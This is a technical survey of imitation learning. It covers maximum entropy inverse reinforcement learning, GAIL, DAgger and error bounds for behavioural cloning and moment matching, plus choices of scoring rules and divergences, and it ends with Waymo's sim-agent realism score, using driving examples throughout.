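Suppose three routes lead to the driver's office. Routes 1 and 2 each include one left turn, route 3 has none, and she averages 0.4 left turns per trip. She might take route 1 on 40 per cent of trips and route 3 on the rest, or split her trips the same way between routes 2 and 3. The maximum entropy distribution gives routes 1 and 2 a probability of 20 per cent each and route 3 a probability of 60 per cent. If she always avoids route 2 because of its bad road surface, this prediction is wrong, and adding road surface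 to the features corrects it.

When the outcomes of actions are certain, the maximum entropy distribution always has the form

P(path) = exp(θ·f)/Z

where f lists the path's feature totals, θ lists the weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, the weight on left turns is −1.10, so each left turn cuts a route's probability to a third. To find the weights, the learner starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts it by the difference between the demonstrator's feature totals and the model's. A weight of zero predicts 0.67 left turns per trip. That is more than the driver's 0.4, so the weight has to fall. The adjustments stop when the totals match, and the resulting weights are also the ones that give the recorded paths the highest probability.

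Gleave and Toyer mention a further justification for the maximum entropy distribution, which is that it has the smallest worst-case log loss of any prediction. Predicting 20, 20 and 60 per cent gives an expected log loss of 0.95 however the driver divides her trips between routes 1 and 2. Predicting 40, 0 and 60 per cent gives a loss of 0.67 if it is right, but an infinite loss if she ever takes route 2.

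Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They then gave the model the start and end of 7,403 new trips. On average, its most likely route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the real one, compared with 72 per cent for a model that predicts the fastest route. It matched at least 90 per cent of the real route on 53 per cent of trips, compared with 43 per cent for the fastest-route model. The 22 features captured some of the drivers' preferences, but the model still missed more than a tenth of the route on almost half the trips.

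Maximising the entropy of whole paths can bias the learner when outcomes are random. If one road is icy and a car on it may end up in several different places, taking that road spreads probability over more paths. This biases the learner towards the icy road for a reason unrelated to the driver's behaviour. Later versions fix this by maximising causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the policy's own choices. Gleave and Toyer recommend causal entropy whenever outcomes are random.

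### Doing better than the demonstrator

Matching feature expectations also reproduces the demonstrator's faults if the features capture them. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), point out that under Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, the learner will do almost as well as the expert, but also "almost as badly".

Their alternative requires one more piece of knowledge from the developer, the sign of each weight. A developer might know that collisions are bad and smooth braking is good without knowing how many jolts are worth avoiding one collision. After reversing the bad features, so that more of every feature is better, the developer can assume that all the weights are at least zero and add up to 1. The learner then looks for the mixture of policies ψ that achieves

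v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E]

The method works as a game in which the learner chooses policies and an opponent chooses the feature weights that make the learner look worst relative to the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator is a driver who scores 0.6 for safe distance and 0.5 for smooth braking, and the best available policy scores 0.7 and 0.9. The opponent does best by putting all the weight on safe distance, where the policy is only 0.1 ahead. The policy therefore beats the driver by at least 0.1 under any permitted weights. Exact matching would have lowered the policy's scores to the driver's.

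The value v* is never negative because, for any fixed weights, some policy does at least as well as the demonstrator. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the learner does no worse by choosing its policy before its opponent chooses the weights.

The algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then reduces the weight of each feature, more so where the policy is further ahead of the demonstrator, so the weight shifts towards the features on which the policy lags. After many rounds, the learner mixes all the policies it found. The number of rounds grows with ln k, compared with k ln k for Abbeel and Ng's method. Joshi and colleagues' learner resembles this algorithm, but with marking schemes in place of features.

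The improvement depends on getting the signs right. If a developer lists following distance as a good feature, a policy could score higher than the driver by staying 300 metres behind the next car and holding up traffic. The driver's own 30-metre gap contained information about how far back to stay, but the sign overrides it by treating more distance as better. A developer who is unsure of a sign can list both the feature and its negative. The opponent can then penalise a deviation in either direction, so the learner's best choice is to match the demonstrator on that feature.

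### What happens as the list grows

Adding features reduces the risk of leaving out one that matters. In the extreme case, which Abbeel and Ng mention, there is a separate feature for every combination of a state and an action, and a weighted sum of the features can express any reward. The feature expectations then record how often, with discounting, the policy takes each action in each state. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, call this the occupancy measure ρ, and it determines the policy:

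π(a|s) = ρ(s, a)/(sum of ρ(s, a′) over all actions a′)

If the driver's discounted total for braking at a yellow light is 8 and her total for driving on is 2, a policy that matches both totals brakes there 80 per cent of the time. So a policy that matches all these features also matches her action probabilities in every state she reaches. In states she never reaches, such as the flooded underpass, the formula gives zero divided by zero.

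Matching the demonstrator's recorded states exactly is impractical because a finite recording contains only a tiny fraction of the possible states, and an exact match would keep the policy from entering any others. Matching only a short list of features can constrain the policy too little. Ho and Ermon note that feature matching generally fails to produce expert-like behaviour unless someone designs the features very carefully.

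Their method, usually known by its initials as GAIL, replaces the list with a neural network called a discriminator. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Run the current policy, then train the discriminator to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's.
2. Use reinforcement learning to move the policy towards pairs that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's.

If the discriminator were as good as possible, this process would minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they are identical. The developer no longer has to remember the horn, because the discriminator can detect any difference in its use that shows in the data, but it can detect a difference in humming just as well. A developer who wants the policy to ignore the hum must keep it out of the data or design the weighting to discount it.

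Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and two feature-matching methods on nine simulated control tasks, using trained policies as the experts. GAIL almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance on the more complex tasks. It equalled the expert on a simulated humanoid, where behavioural cloning never got above 60 per cent. Both feature-matching methods did worse than random actions on Ant, a four-legged robot. Behavioural cloning did better than GAIL on a simple reaching task, where it needed fewer demonstrations. GAIL also needed about as much practice in the simulator as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward.

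### Matching without an opponent

Training a policy against a discriminator can be unstable, and the older methods solve a complete reinforcement-learning problem in every round. More recent work avoids both problems by using successor features, which are feature expectations calculated separately for each starting state. Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021), in *Successor Feature Sets*, use the example of a coloured maze, where the features are the amounts of red, green and blue in the agent's current square. A policy's successor features at each square are the expected discounted totals of each colour the agent will see from there. Brantley and colleagues compute these totals for all policies at once, so they can find a policy that imitates a new demonstration without further training. Their implementation works only in small, fully known environments.

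Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, use the same predictions in larger environments. One neural network predicts the policy's successor features, and another chooses actions. Training adjusts the actions to reduce

½‖ψ_π − ψ_E‖²

where ψ_π and ψ_E are the policy's and the expert's feature expectations from the start of the task. If the policy uses the horn too much, each update pushes it to use the horn a little less. The gap between the two sets of feature expectations therefore does the work of the reward weights, and there is no discriminator or reward model to train.

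Jain and colleagues also learn these features in training, using a skill-discovery technique that looks for features that distinguish many kinds of behaviour. The features depend only on states, so the method can learn from demonstrations that don't record actions, such as videos or motion capture. With a single demonstration per task, it scored 16 per cent higher than competing methods on average across ten simulated control tasks.

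However, the guarantee depends on whether the features can express the expert's reward. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that ensuring this is not generally possible without expert knowledge. They expect features that separate diverse behaviours to be rich enough, and their results support this for simulated bodies that walk and balance. A rare but important difference, such as running a red light once in a thousand trips, might not have its own feature.

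### When the learner matches luck

A recording reflects chance as well as the demonstrator's choices. Suppose a driver happens to meet an unusual number of red lights during the recording. A learner that matches her average waiting time might take detours to find more red lights, which she would never do.

Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation*, prove that this can happen. They study moment matching, in which they include both GAIL and Ziebart and colleagues' method. A moment is the expected value of any function of behaviour, so feature expectations are one kind of moment.

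Their example has two states and two actions. The expert always takes the same action, which leads to either state with equal probability. The agent then stays in that state for the rest of the task, earning 1 point per step in state 1 and nothing in state 2. The expert might easily end up in state 2 in 55 of 100 demonstrations. A learner that aims to match this 55 per cent can do so only by sometimes taking the action that the expert never takes. Its actions then match the demonstrations less well at the first step, but its states match them better at every later step. If the task lasts 100 steps, the learner earns about 45 points on average instead of the expert's 50. Behavioural cloning avoids this mistake here because it copies the one action that the expert takes.

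For a task of H steps and N demonstrations, the worst-case shortfall of moment matching is proportional to H/√N, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. The worst-case shortfall of behavioural cloning is proportional to H²/N, which falls faster with more data but rises faster with the length of the task. Ignoring constants and the number of states, moment matching has the smaller worst-case shortfall until N reaches H², or 10,000 demonstrations for a 100-step task.

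Swamy and colleagues' remedy, replay estimation, reduces sampling error before matching begins. They train a policy by behavioural cloning on part of the data and run it many times in a simulator. They estimate the expert's moments from these simulated runs where the recordings show clearly what the expert would do, and from the remaining demonstrations elsewhere. In the two-state example, repeating the expert's action thousands of times brings the estimate for state 2 from 55 per cent back to about 50, so the learner has much less reason to take the other action. The worst-case shortfall becomes proportional to H^(3/2)/N or H/√N, whichever is smaller. The method also improved performance on several simulated control tasks. It requires an accurate simulator. If red lights were more common in the simulator than on real roads, for example, the corrected estimate of waiting time would be wrong.

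## In which situations must the match hold?

The worst-case shortfall of behavioural cloning grows with the square of the task's length because a policy's mistakes can lead it into situations that no recording covers. The training data don't determine what it does there, so one mistake can lead to more.

Suppose a trip has 100 steps, the policy has a 1 per cent chance of making its first mistake at each step, and after that mistake it gets every remaining step wrong. It then makes about 37 mistakes per trip on average, compared with 1 if mistakes had no effect on later steps. Researchers call this problem compounding errors. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a general bound for a policy that disagrees with the demonstrator with probability ε per step in the demonstrator's situations. If the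 penalty at each step is at most 1, the policy's total penalty over T steps can exceed the demonstrator's by up to εT², so doubling the length of the task can quadruple the excess.

A test on held-out recordings only measures a policy's errors in situations that the demonstrator reached, so it doesn't reveal failures in other situations. Gao and colleagues advise engineers whose policy fails in use to check, among other things, whether the demonstrations cover the situations it encounters before they blame supervised learning itself.

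More recordings of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a simple linear controller to steer a kart in a racing game, using images from a person's driving. The track floats in space, and the controller kept falling off. Training on extra laps didn't reduce the number of falls, because the person's laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from the controller's mistakes. A similar problem occurred in Super Mario Bros., where the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. The policy trained to copy it often got stuck right against an obstacle, because it had no example of what to do from there.

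### Asking the demonstrator again

Ross and colleagues' solution is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the demonstrator's advice in the situations that the policy gets into:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrator's recordings.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and go back to step 2.

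After the last round, the engineer keeps whichever policy performed best in validation. In the kart game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images. The kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never fell off after 15. In the Mario game, the policy got stuck against obstacles in earlier rounds and then learned to get past them.

DAgger requires a demonstrator who is available throughout training, and it collects data while the policy is still making mistakes, which is fine in a game but much less so on a motorway. DAgger's guarantee also assumes that some policy in the learner's class can imitate the demonstrator well across all the situations collected. If the class is too simple for that, further rounds won't remove the remaining errors.

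### Three kinds of moment

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) classifies imitation methods by what they compare and in which situations. It starts from the imitation gap, the demonstrator's expected total reward minus the policy's, under a reward function the learner doesn't see. The gap can be written in three ways, and each leads to a different kind of moment for the learner to match.

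Matching reward moments means running the policy, adding up each candidate reward along its trajectories, and comparing the totals with those along the demonstrator's trajectories. The learner needs the environment or an accurate simulator, but it needs only recordings of the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching and GAIL are both examples.

The other two kinds use Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the expected total reward from taking it now and following some specified policy afterwards. To match off-policy Q-value moments, the learner compares the value of the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation with the value of the action the policy would take there, assuming that the policy has control from then on. These differences add up exactly to the imitation gap, because each one measures the effect of letting the driver control the car for one more step before the policy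 takes over. Over all T steps, they cover the full change from a trip driven entirely by the policy to one driven entirely by her.

The true Q-values are unknown, so the learner is trained to make the difference small for every function in a large class that contains them. This requires only recordings. Swamy and colleagues place behavioural cloning in this group.

Matching on-policy Q-value moments means comparing the policy with the demonstrator in the situations the policy reaches, using values that assume the demonstrator takes over after the next action. The learner therefore needs both the environment and a live demonstrator who can say what they would do in those situations. DAgger matches moments of this type.

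The table gives the order of the worst-case gap for each kind, leaving out constants. T is now the number of steps, and H measures how much a mistake worsens the outcome when the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards.

| Moments matched | Whose trajectories | Environment needed? | Live demonstrator needed? | Worst-case gap | ε = 0.01, T = 100, H = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | The policy's against the demonstrator's | Yes | No | εT | 1 |
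| Off-policy Q-value | The demonstrator's | No | No | εT² | 100 |
| On-policy Q-value | The policy's | Yes | Yes | εHT | 5 |

Here ε is the average mismatch per step that remains after training, measured on the function in the class where it is largest. Swamy and colleagues measure it relative to the range of the functions, and the ranges differ, so the same ε is harder to reach in some rows than in others. Rewards lie between −1 and 1 per step, so no two policies can differ by more than 200 points over 100 steps. With its constant of 2 included, the off-policy bound is also 200, so in this example it adds no information.

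### Mistakes that can't be undone

In CLIFF, a single wrong action sends the learner over the edge, where it stays and loses a point at every step. Suppose a policy always takes the wrong action at the first of 100 steps but would copy the demonstrator perfectly at the other 99. Its average mismatch in the demonstrator's situations is 0.01, yet it loses 100 points on every trip. Matching reward moments requires running the policy, so the fall counts as a mismatch at every step. To keep the average mismatch at 0.01, the policy can then fall on only one trip in 100, so it loses an average of 1 point per trip.

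In LOOP, a wrong action leads to a state that the demonstrator never visits but would know how to get straight back from. A cloned policy has no data for that state and could keep making errors there for the rest of the task. A learner that can query the demonstrator there avoids this problem.

The recoverability constant H measures this difference. It is an upper limit on how much the expected total reward can change if one action replaces the demonstrator's choice and the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. H is roughly the number of steps the demonstrator needs to recover from any mistake. LOOP has an H of 1. In CLIFF, H is about as large as T, so the on-policy bound of εHT becomes εT², which is no better than the off-policy bound.

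Swamy and colleagues stress that H depends on the rewards under consideration as well as on the demonstrator. For example, a driver may need five steps to bring a car back from the crash barrier. If the reward depends only on the car's position, H is about 5. But if the reward also includes a point per step for undamaged paint, an early scrape loses the driver a point at every later step, so H is close to T.

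When mistakes can't be undone, a live demonstrator doesn't solve the problem. Swamy and colleagues prove that an error rate of κ, even in a single state, can then produce a gap on the order of κT². The gap stays proportional to T only if the policy's error rate shrinks as the task gets longer. This suggests that a policy should match the demonstrator most exactly in situations where a mistake is permanent, even if they are rare.

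Reward matching has the smallest bound, but it can require a much harder search. If every step offers two actions and each sequence of actions leads somewhere different, a 20-step task has more than a million possible trajectories. The learner has to consider whole trajectories because earlier actions affect later states. Methods based on Q-values can treat each step separately, which leaves 40 options.

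Even with the right situations, a learner can compare the wrong features of behavior. In a simulated flying task, the demonstrator swerved sometimes left and sometimes right to avoid trees. DAgger learned the average of the two and flew into the first tree. Swamy and colleagues' on-policy method got through the forest when they gave it moments that measured whether the aircraft swerved out of the way in either direction.

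### Do errors have to compound?

Behavioural cloning often works better than an εT² bound would suggest. It reached the expert's performance on both of the simulated control tasks that Swamy and colleagues used, given enough recordings. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that much of the apparent disadvantage comes from how earlier researchers analysed it. They study behavioural cloning with log loss and prove that, for a deterministic demonstrator, who always takes the same action in the same situation, the imitation gap is at most

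8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n

with probability 1 − δ. Here n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and total rewards lie between 0 and R. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the policy loses at most 1.4 per cent of R, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn a point, R equals T, and the bound grows in proportion to T instead of T².

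The older analysis first bounds the average error per step, which is on the order of log(|Π|/δ)/n, and then multiplies it by RT to allow for the consequences. Foster and colleagues instead bound the probability that the policy and the demonstrator disagree anywhere on a trip. Their argument has four parts:

1. Minimising log loss amounts to maximum likelihood estimation of the distribution over whole trajectories. With enough demonstrations, the learned distribution is close to the demonstrator's, and the bound on the distance between them doesn't contain T.
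2. If the two distributions are close, the probability of any disagreement during a trip is small.
3. This probability is the same on the policy's trips as on the demonstrator's, because the two are identical up to the first disagreement.
4. A trip with a disagreement loses at most R.

The third part prevents the extra factor of T because the learner can measure disagreement on the demonstrator's trips and get the correct value for its own trips.

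This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic. A policy with a 1 per cent chance of a mistake at each step will still make at least one mistake on 63 per cent of 100-step trips. Foster and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, training with log loss produces a policy that disagrees with the demonstrator on only a small fraction of trips.

One of those assumptions is that the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates. If the best candidate still makes errors at a fixed rate per step, the factor of T can return. The kart's linear controller probably couldn't reproduce a person's steering, which would help explain why extra laps made no difference. Foster and colleagues obtain a bound without T even when no candidate matches the demonstrator exactly, but only if some candidate is close to the demonstrator over whole trajectories. This is a stronger requirement than a low error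 rate per step.

The bound also assumes that log|Π| doesn't grow with the length of the task, T. This is reasonable if the same network chooses the action at every step, as in almost all practical work. If the learner has to find a separate rule for each step, log|Π| grows with T and the bound is again quadratic in T. DAgger can then do better, provided mistakes are recoverable.

A demonstrator who sometimes varies her actions at random is harder to imitate. The main term in the bound is then proportional to √(σ² log(|Π|/δ)/n), where σ² measures how much her random choices affect the reward. Random humming adds nothing to σ² if it doesn't affect the reward, but random braking might add a lot. In the worst case, with rewards at every step, the number of demonstrations needed grows with T², even with a live demonstrator.

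If every candidate policy is deterministic and one of them fits the recordings perfectly, counting wrong actions gives a guarantee similar to that of log loss. In practice, though, training rarely finds a perfect fit. With a small optimisation error, the guarantee for counting wrong actions grows by a factor of T again, while the one for log loss doesn't.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory using trained neural networks as demonstrators. When they lengthened the task from 50 to 500 steps, the gap hardly changed for a simulated walking robot and shrank slightly for the Atari game Beamrider, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more data. The gap grew with length when the task was to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, which they attribute to longer sequences requiring a more complex policy. The experiments were designed to meet most of the theory's assumptions. The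 learner had the same architecture as the demonstrator, and for the robot and the Atari game the researchers removed the randomness from the demonstrator's actions. The results therefore support the theory, but they don't show how often human demonstrations meet its conditions.

### What a live demonstrator still adds

Under these assumptions, a live demonstrator can't improve the worst case. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states and two actions in which every method loses at least on the order of T/n, even though mistakes are recoverable. They also describe tasks where live advice helps a lot for other reasons. In one, the demonstrator's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but the second action can correct any mistake in the first. A learner with only recordings has to master that pattern, while DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn the correction.

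Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) generalize this idea in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* Their algorithm, OVI, matches on-policy Q-value moments one step of the task at a time. It works if the learner can represent the demonstrator's Q-values, even if it can't represent the demonstrator's policy. For example, if two lanes are equally good, the learner has to represent only their equal value, not how the driver chooses between them.

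Recordings alone can't provide this benefit in general. Viano and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the number of demonstrations an offline learner needs must grow with either the number of states or the complexity of the demonstrator's policy class. A policy free to choose any equally good action may leave the demonstrator's usual situations without making a mistake. If the driver always takes the left lane and the policy takes the right one, the recordings don't show how she would handle traffic joining from the right. Joshi and colleagues avoided this difficulty because their learner gives its whole answer as one action. In a task with many steps, a policy that doesn't have to copy the demonstrator's choices can need more advice.

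Viano and colleagues also tested learners whose networks were smaller than the demonstrator's. OVI did better than behavioural cloning, DAgger and an offline method based on Q-values, and its advantage was largest when the learner's network was much smaller. The theoretical guarantee is less encouraging, because the number of questions to the demonstrator can grow with the fifth power of the task's length and with 1/ε⁴, where ε is the allowed gap.

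### Faster rates for learning a reward

A learner that can practise in the environment but can't question the demonstrator may use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward and then finds a good policy for it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) improves the rate at which the bound on the error shrinks from 1/√n to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Ten times as many demonstrations now reduce the bound to about a tenth, compared with about a third before.

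The error here is how far the KL divergence from the demonstrator's distribution over trajectories to the policy's exceeds what the best reward in the class would leave. The result requires the reward to be a weighted sum of features and the method to include an entropy term, as maximum causal entropy does. Different weights must also lead to different behaviour, and there must be enough demonstrations for the rate to apply. The demonstrations needn't cover every state, and the true reward needn't be in the class.

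The faster rate doesn't necessarily carry over to the imitation gap. With an entropy term, the learned policy is always somewhat random. If the demonstrator is too, Foster and colleagues' analysis implies that the gap in reward may still shrink only as 1/√n. According to *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), the number of demonstrations that adversarial methods need grows as 1/ε when the environment is deterministic and as 1/ε² when it is random, where ε is the allowed gap. For behavioural cloning, the number grows as 1/ε if the demonstrator is deterministic.

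When outcomes are certain, this form of inverse reinforcement learning also minimises log loss over the policies that some reward in the class would produce, as Ziebart and colleagues' method does. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that when outcomes are random, its objective differs from log loss on a finite sample by a term that depends on the chance outcomes in the recorded trips.

The choice between behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning depends partly on whether the demonstrator's policy or her reward is simpler to describe. A taxi driver's turns at thousands of junctions might follow from a few weights on time, tolls and left turns, which favours learning the reward. Behavioural cloning is the better choice if her actions follow a simple rule that no reward in the class would produce. Inverse reinforcement learning also lets the policy plan for the learned reward in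 situations with no recordings. However, the KL divergence in the guarantee averages over the demonstrator's own trips, so a small value is little evidence of what the policy would do at the flooded underpass.

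## How can some features be made to count more than others?

Log loss adds up errors over everything in a recording, so errors in predicting an hour of humming can outweigh errors at twenty red lights. An engineer who cares more about the red lights needs a different score. In *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* (2016), the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed designing such scores. She argued that we often care more about how good an imitation is in some respects than in others, so copying a person in every respect would waste effort.

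### Moments, rewards and sums of scores

In Taylor's simplest case, people answer a question with a number. A predictor outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian (a bell curve), and training adjusts both to make people's recorded answers as probable as possible. The imitator then answers by drawing a number from the curve. The best-fitting curve has the same mean and standard deviation as the human answers, so the imitator reproduces those two moments but not necessarily any other feature of the answers' distribution.

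How much this loses depends on how people's answers are distributed. If the answers cluster around 50, a bell curve may be a good copy. If half the people answer 0 and half answer 100, the mean and the standard deviation are both 50, and the curve matches both exactly. But many of its samples are answers that nobody gave: about 38 per cent fall between 25 and 75, and about 32 per cent fall below 0 or above 100.

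Taylor's less trivial example is a variant of inverse reinforcement learning, for tasks where the person takes a sequence of actions. The predictor outputs a reward function, such as a list of weights on features of the situation. A model of someone who pursues that reward imperfectly converts the weights into action probabilities, and training makes the model assign high probability to what the person did. To imitate the person, the system runs the model with the predicted reward. The predictor is again estimating moments, in this case how often the person moves between states with different features. The approach resembles Ziebart and colleagues' method for taxi routes, but the predictor can output different weights for each new task, so the weights for a commuter can differ from those for a tourist. The model treats any habit that the features can't express as noise.

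She also suggested adding proper scoring rules together. For example, one part of the score could be the log loss on the person's actions, and the other could measure how well the imitator's moments match:

loss = log loss + λ × moment loss

The moment loss could be the squared difference between a feature's recorded value and the value the imitator expects, and λ is its weight. Reporting the true distribution gives the best expected value for each part of the sum, and therefore for the sum itself, so the sum is also proper.

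Taylor notes in passing that proper scoring rules correspond to convex functions, whose graphs curve upwards. Choosing a function already weights some mistakes more than others, because the penalty for a mistake is larger where the graph curves more sharply. Log loss and the Brier score, for example, are both proper. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability of an event and what happened (1 or 0). Suppose a driver makes an emergency stop at 1 junction in 100 and the policy does so at 1 in 1,000, while she brakes at half of all yellow lights and the policy brakes at 40 per cent. Under log loss, the penalty for the emergency-stop error is about two thirds of the penalty for the yellow-light error. Under the Brier score, it is less than a hundredth. An engineer who worries about rare events therefore has a reason to prefer log loss, even before adding explicit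 weights.

### When the weights matter

If the learner can represent the human distribution exactly and has plenty of data, the value of λ makes no difference. Log loss is minimized only at the human distribution, and the moment loss is also at its minimum there, so their sum has the same minimum whether λ is 0.1 or 1,000. A learner that can give every whole number its own probability will put half on 0 and half on 100 in either case.

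Weights change the result when the learner cannot match every feature of the human answers. Suppose it can produce only bell curves centred on 50. People never answer outside the range from 0 to 100, so the engineer adds a moment loss, weighted by λ, for the share of answers outside it. With λ = 0, the best standard deviation is 50 and 32 per cent of answers fall outside the range. With λ = 10, the best standard deviation is about 34 and the share outside drops to 14 per cent. But the share between 25 and 75, where people never answer either, rises from 38 to 54 per cent, because the engineer added no loss for that feature.

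The list of features is sufficient in this example. On a scale from 0 to 100, the largest possible standard deviation is 50, and only an even split between 0 and 100 reaches it. A learner that matched people's mean and standard deviation and gave no answers outside the range would therefore copy them perfectly. No bell curve can meet all three conditions, whatever weights the features are given.

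Weights also matter when data are few, because a learner usually starts with a default that a small number of recordings only partly shifts. Suppose the default is equivalent to ten imaginary red lights, with the driver stopping at five. The real driver stops at all 20 red lights in the recording. The learner then estimates her probability of stopping as (20 + 5)/(20 + 10), or 83 per cent. If the engineer makes each recorded stop count ten times, the estimate rises to (200 + 5)/(200 + 10), or 98 per cent. With 2,000 recorded red lights, the extra weight raises the estimate by only about a quarter of a percentage point. An unrestricted learner with no default would reproduce the sample under any of these weights.

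Dropping the log loss altogether is more drastic, because a moment loss alone accepts every distribution with the right moments. For example, an imitator could answer 50 three quarters of the time, −50 an eighth of the time and 150 an eighth of the time. Its mean and standard deviation would both be 50, the same as people's, but it would never give an answer that any person gave. Even a small weight on log loss would rule this imitator out, because the imitator gives the real answers zero probability. This is probably the best argument for Taylor's sum, in which the moment loss emphasises what matters most and the log loss keeps the rest of the behaviour close to the person's. Taylor left open how safe an imitator trained on a selective metric would be.

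### The direction of a divergence as a hidden weight

Even when an engineer sets no explicit weights, the choice of divergence determines which mistakes are penalized most. As in the yellow-light example, forward KL becomes infinite if the policy never does something that the driver does, and reverse KL becomes infinite if the policy does something that she never does. Each divergence penalizes the other mistake by only −ln(1 − x), where x is the probability of the behaviour that the policy adds or drops, provided that the policy keeps the driver's other behaviours in the same proportions.

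Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, treat both directions as members of one family:

D(p, q) = sum over x of q(x) × f(p(x)/q(x))

Here p is the expert's distribution, q is the learner's, and f is a convex function that sets the penalty for each value of the ratio p/q. Choosing f(u) = u ln u gives forward KL, and f(u) = −ln u gives reverse KL. Other choices give the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAIL minimises, and total variation, which Ke and colleagues connect with DAgger.

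In the smallest example, an expert chooses equally often between two actions, such as steering left or right around an obstacle. The learner can always go left, always go right, or use a mixed policy that sometimes takes a third action, driving into the obstacle. The table compares two of these policies when the mixed one crashes 20 per cent of the time.

| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation |
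|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | infinite | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Left 40%, right 40%, into the obstacle 20% | 0.22 | infinite | 0.07 | 0.20 |

Only reverse KL ranks the policy that never crashes above the mixed policy. Jensen–Shannon and total variation rank the mixed policy higher as long as it crashes less than half the time, and forward KL does so even if it crashes 99 per cent of the time. Ke and colleagues found a similar pattern on a small grid with an undesirable square in the centre. The best policy under reverse KL followed one of the expert's routes, while the best policy under forward KL and Jensen–Shannon interpolated between the routes.

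They argue that dropping a route is the safer way to fail, because the expert has already demonstrated whatever remains, but this depends on what the policy drops. If a driver spends 5 per cent of her time checking her mirrors and the policy never checks them, the reverse KL divergence is only 0.05. It would also be 0.05 if she spent that time humming and the policy never hummed. The direction of the divergence only affects how heavily omissions or additions count in general, so an engineer who needs the mirror checks still has to weight them separately.

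If the learner could mix left and right without ever going straight, all four measures would be zero for the exact copy, so the choice between them wouldn't matter. But an added reward for variety changes the best policy even for a learner that can copy the demonstrator exactly. Suppose a driver brakes at 80 per cent of yellow lights. Under reverse KL with an entropy bonus of weight 0.5, the best policy brakes at 72 per cent. *Flow-ERD* (Hwang, Om and colleagues, 2026) combines reverse KL with an entropy term to train a traffic simulator, and reports that tuning this term recovers most of the variety that the simulator had before the reverse-KL stage, while keeping the gains in realism.

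### Waymo's realism score

The measure of realism in that work comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition run by the self-driving car company. Engineers want to test driving software in simulated traffic where road users react as real ones would. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, an entrant receives one second of recorded movement and a map, and simulates 32 versions of the next eight seconds for every car, pedestrian and cyclist. The current score, from 2025, uses ten features to compare these simulations with what really happened.

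| Group | Features | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Kinematic | Speed, acceleration, turning speed, turning acceleration | 20% |
| Interactive | Collisions (25%), distance to the nearest object, time to collision | 45% |
| Map-based | Driving off the road (25%), running red lights (5%), distance to the road edge | 35% |

Waymo keeps the weights in a configuration file. *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* (Cornelisse) gives the weights for collisions, off-road driving and the kinematic group. The other group totals are consistent with the results Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues published in *RLFTSim* (2026). *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains that collisions get more weight because they are safety-critical failures.

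To score speed, for example, the evaluation sorts a simulated car's speeds from all 32 runs into 20 bins, which gives an estimated probability for each bin. It then looks up the bin that contains the real car's speed at each moment. Ahmadi and colleagues write the full score as

score = sum over features d of w_d × [product of P_d(k*)]^(1/|V|)

where w_d is the weight of feature d, P_d(k*) is the estimated probability of the real value's bin, and the product runs over the |V| combinations of road user and moment. The part in square brackets, with its exponent, is a geometric mean. It equals the exponential of minus the average log loss, so each component is a log loss on one feature, converted so that higher is better. The conversion means that the total is no longer a proper scoring rule. In a scene with one car and a yes-or-no feature, the component is just the probability given to what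 happened, which is the score that favoured always braking at the yellow light.

The bins pool all eight seconds, so the score ignores the order of events. Pooling also prevents a perfect copy from scoring 1. If a real car spends half its time in one speed bin and half in another, even an exact repeat gives each bin a probability of one half and scores 0.5 on speed. PufferDrive's *Waymo Open Sim Agent Challenge (WOSAC) benchmark*, a re-implementation for an open driving simulator, provides reference points from 229 scenes without recorded collisions or off-road driving. It leaves out red lights, and its totals fit the other weights rescaled from 95 to 100 per cent. The 5 per cent weight for red lights is inferred from that fit.

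| | Kinematic | Interactive | Map-based | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled weight | 21% | 47% | 32% | 100% |
| Recorded human driving | 0.606 | 0.846 | 0.961 | 0.832 |
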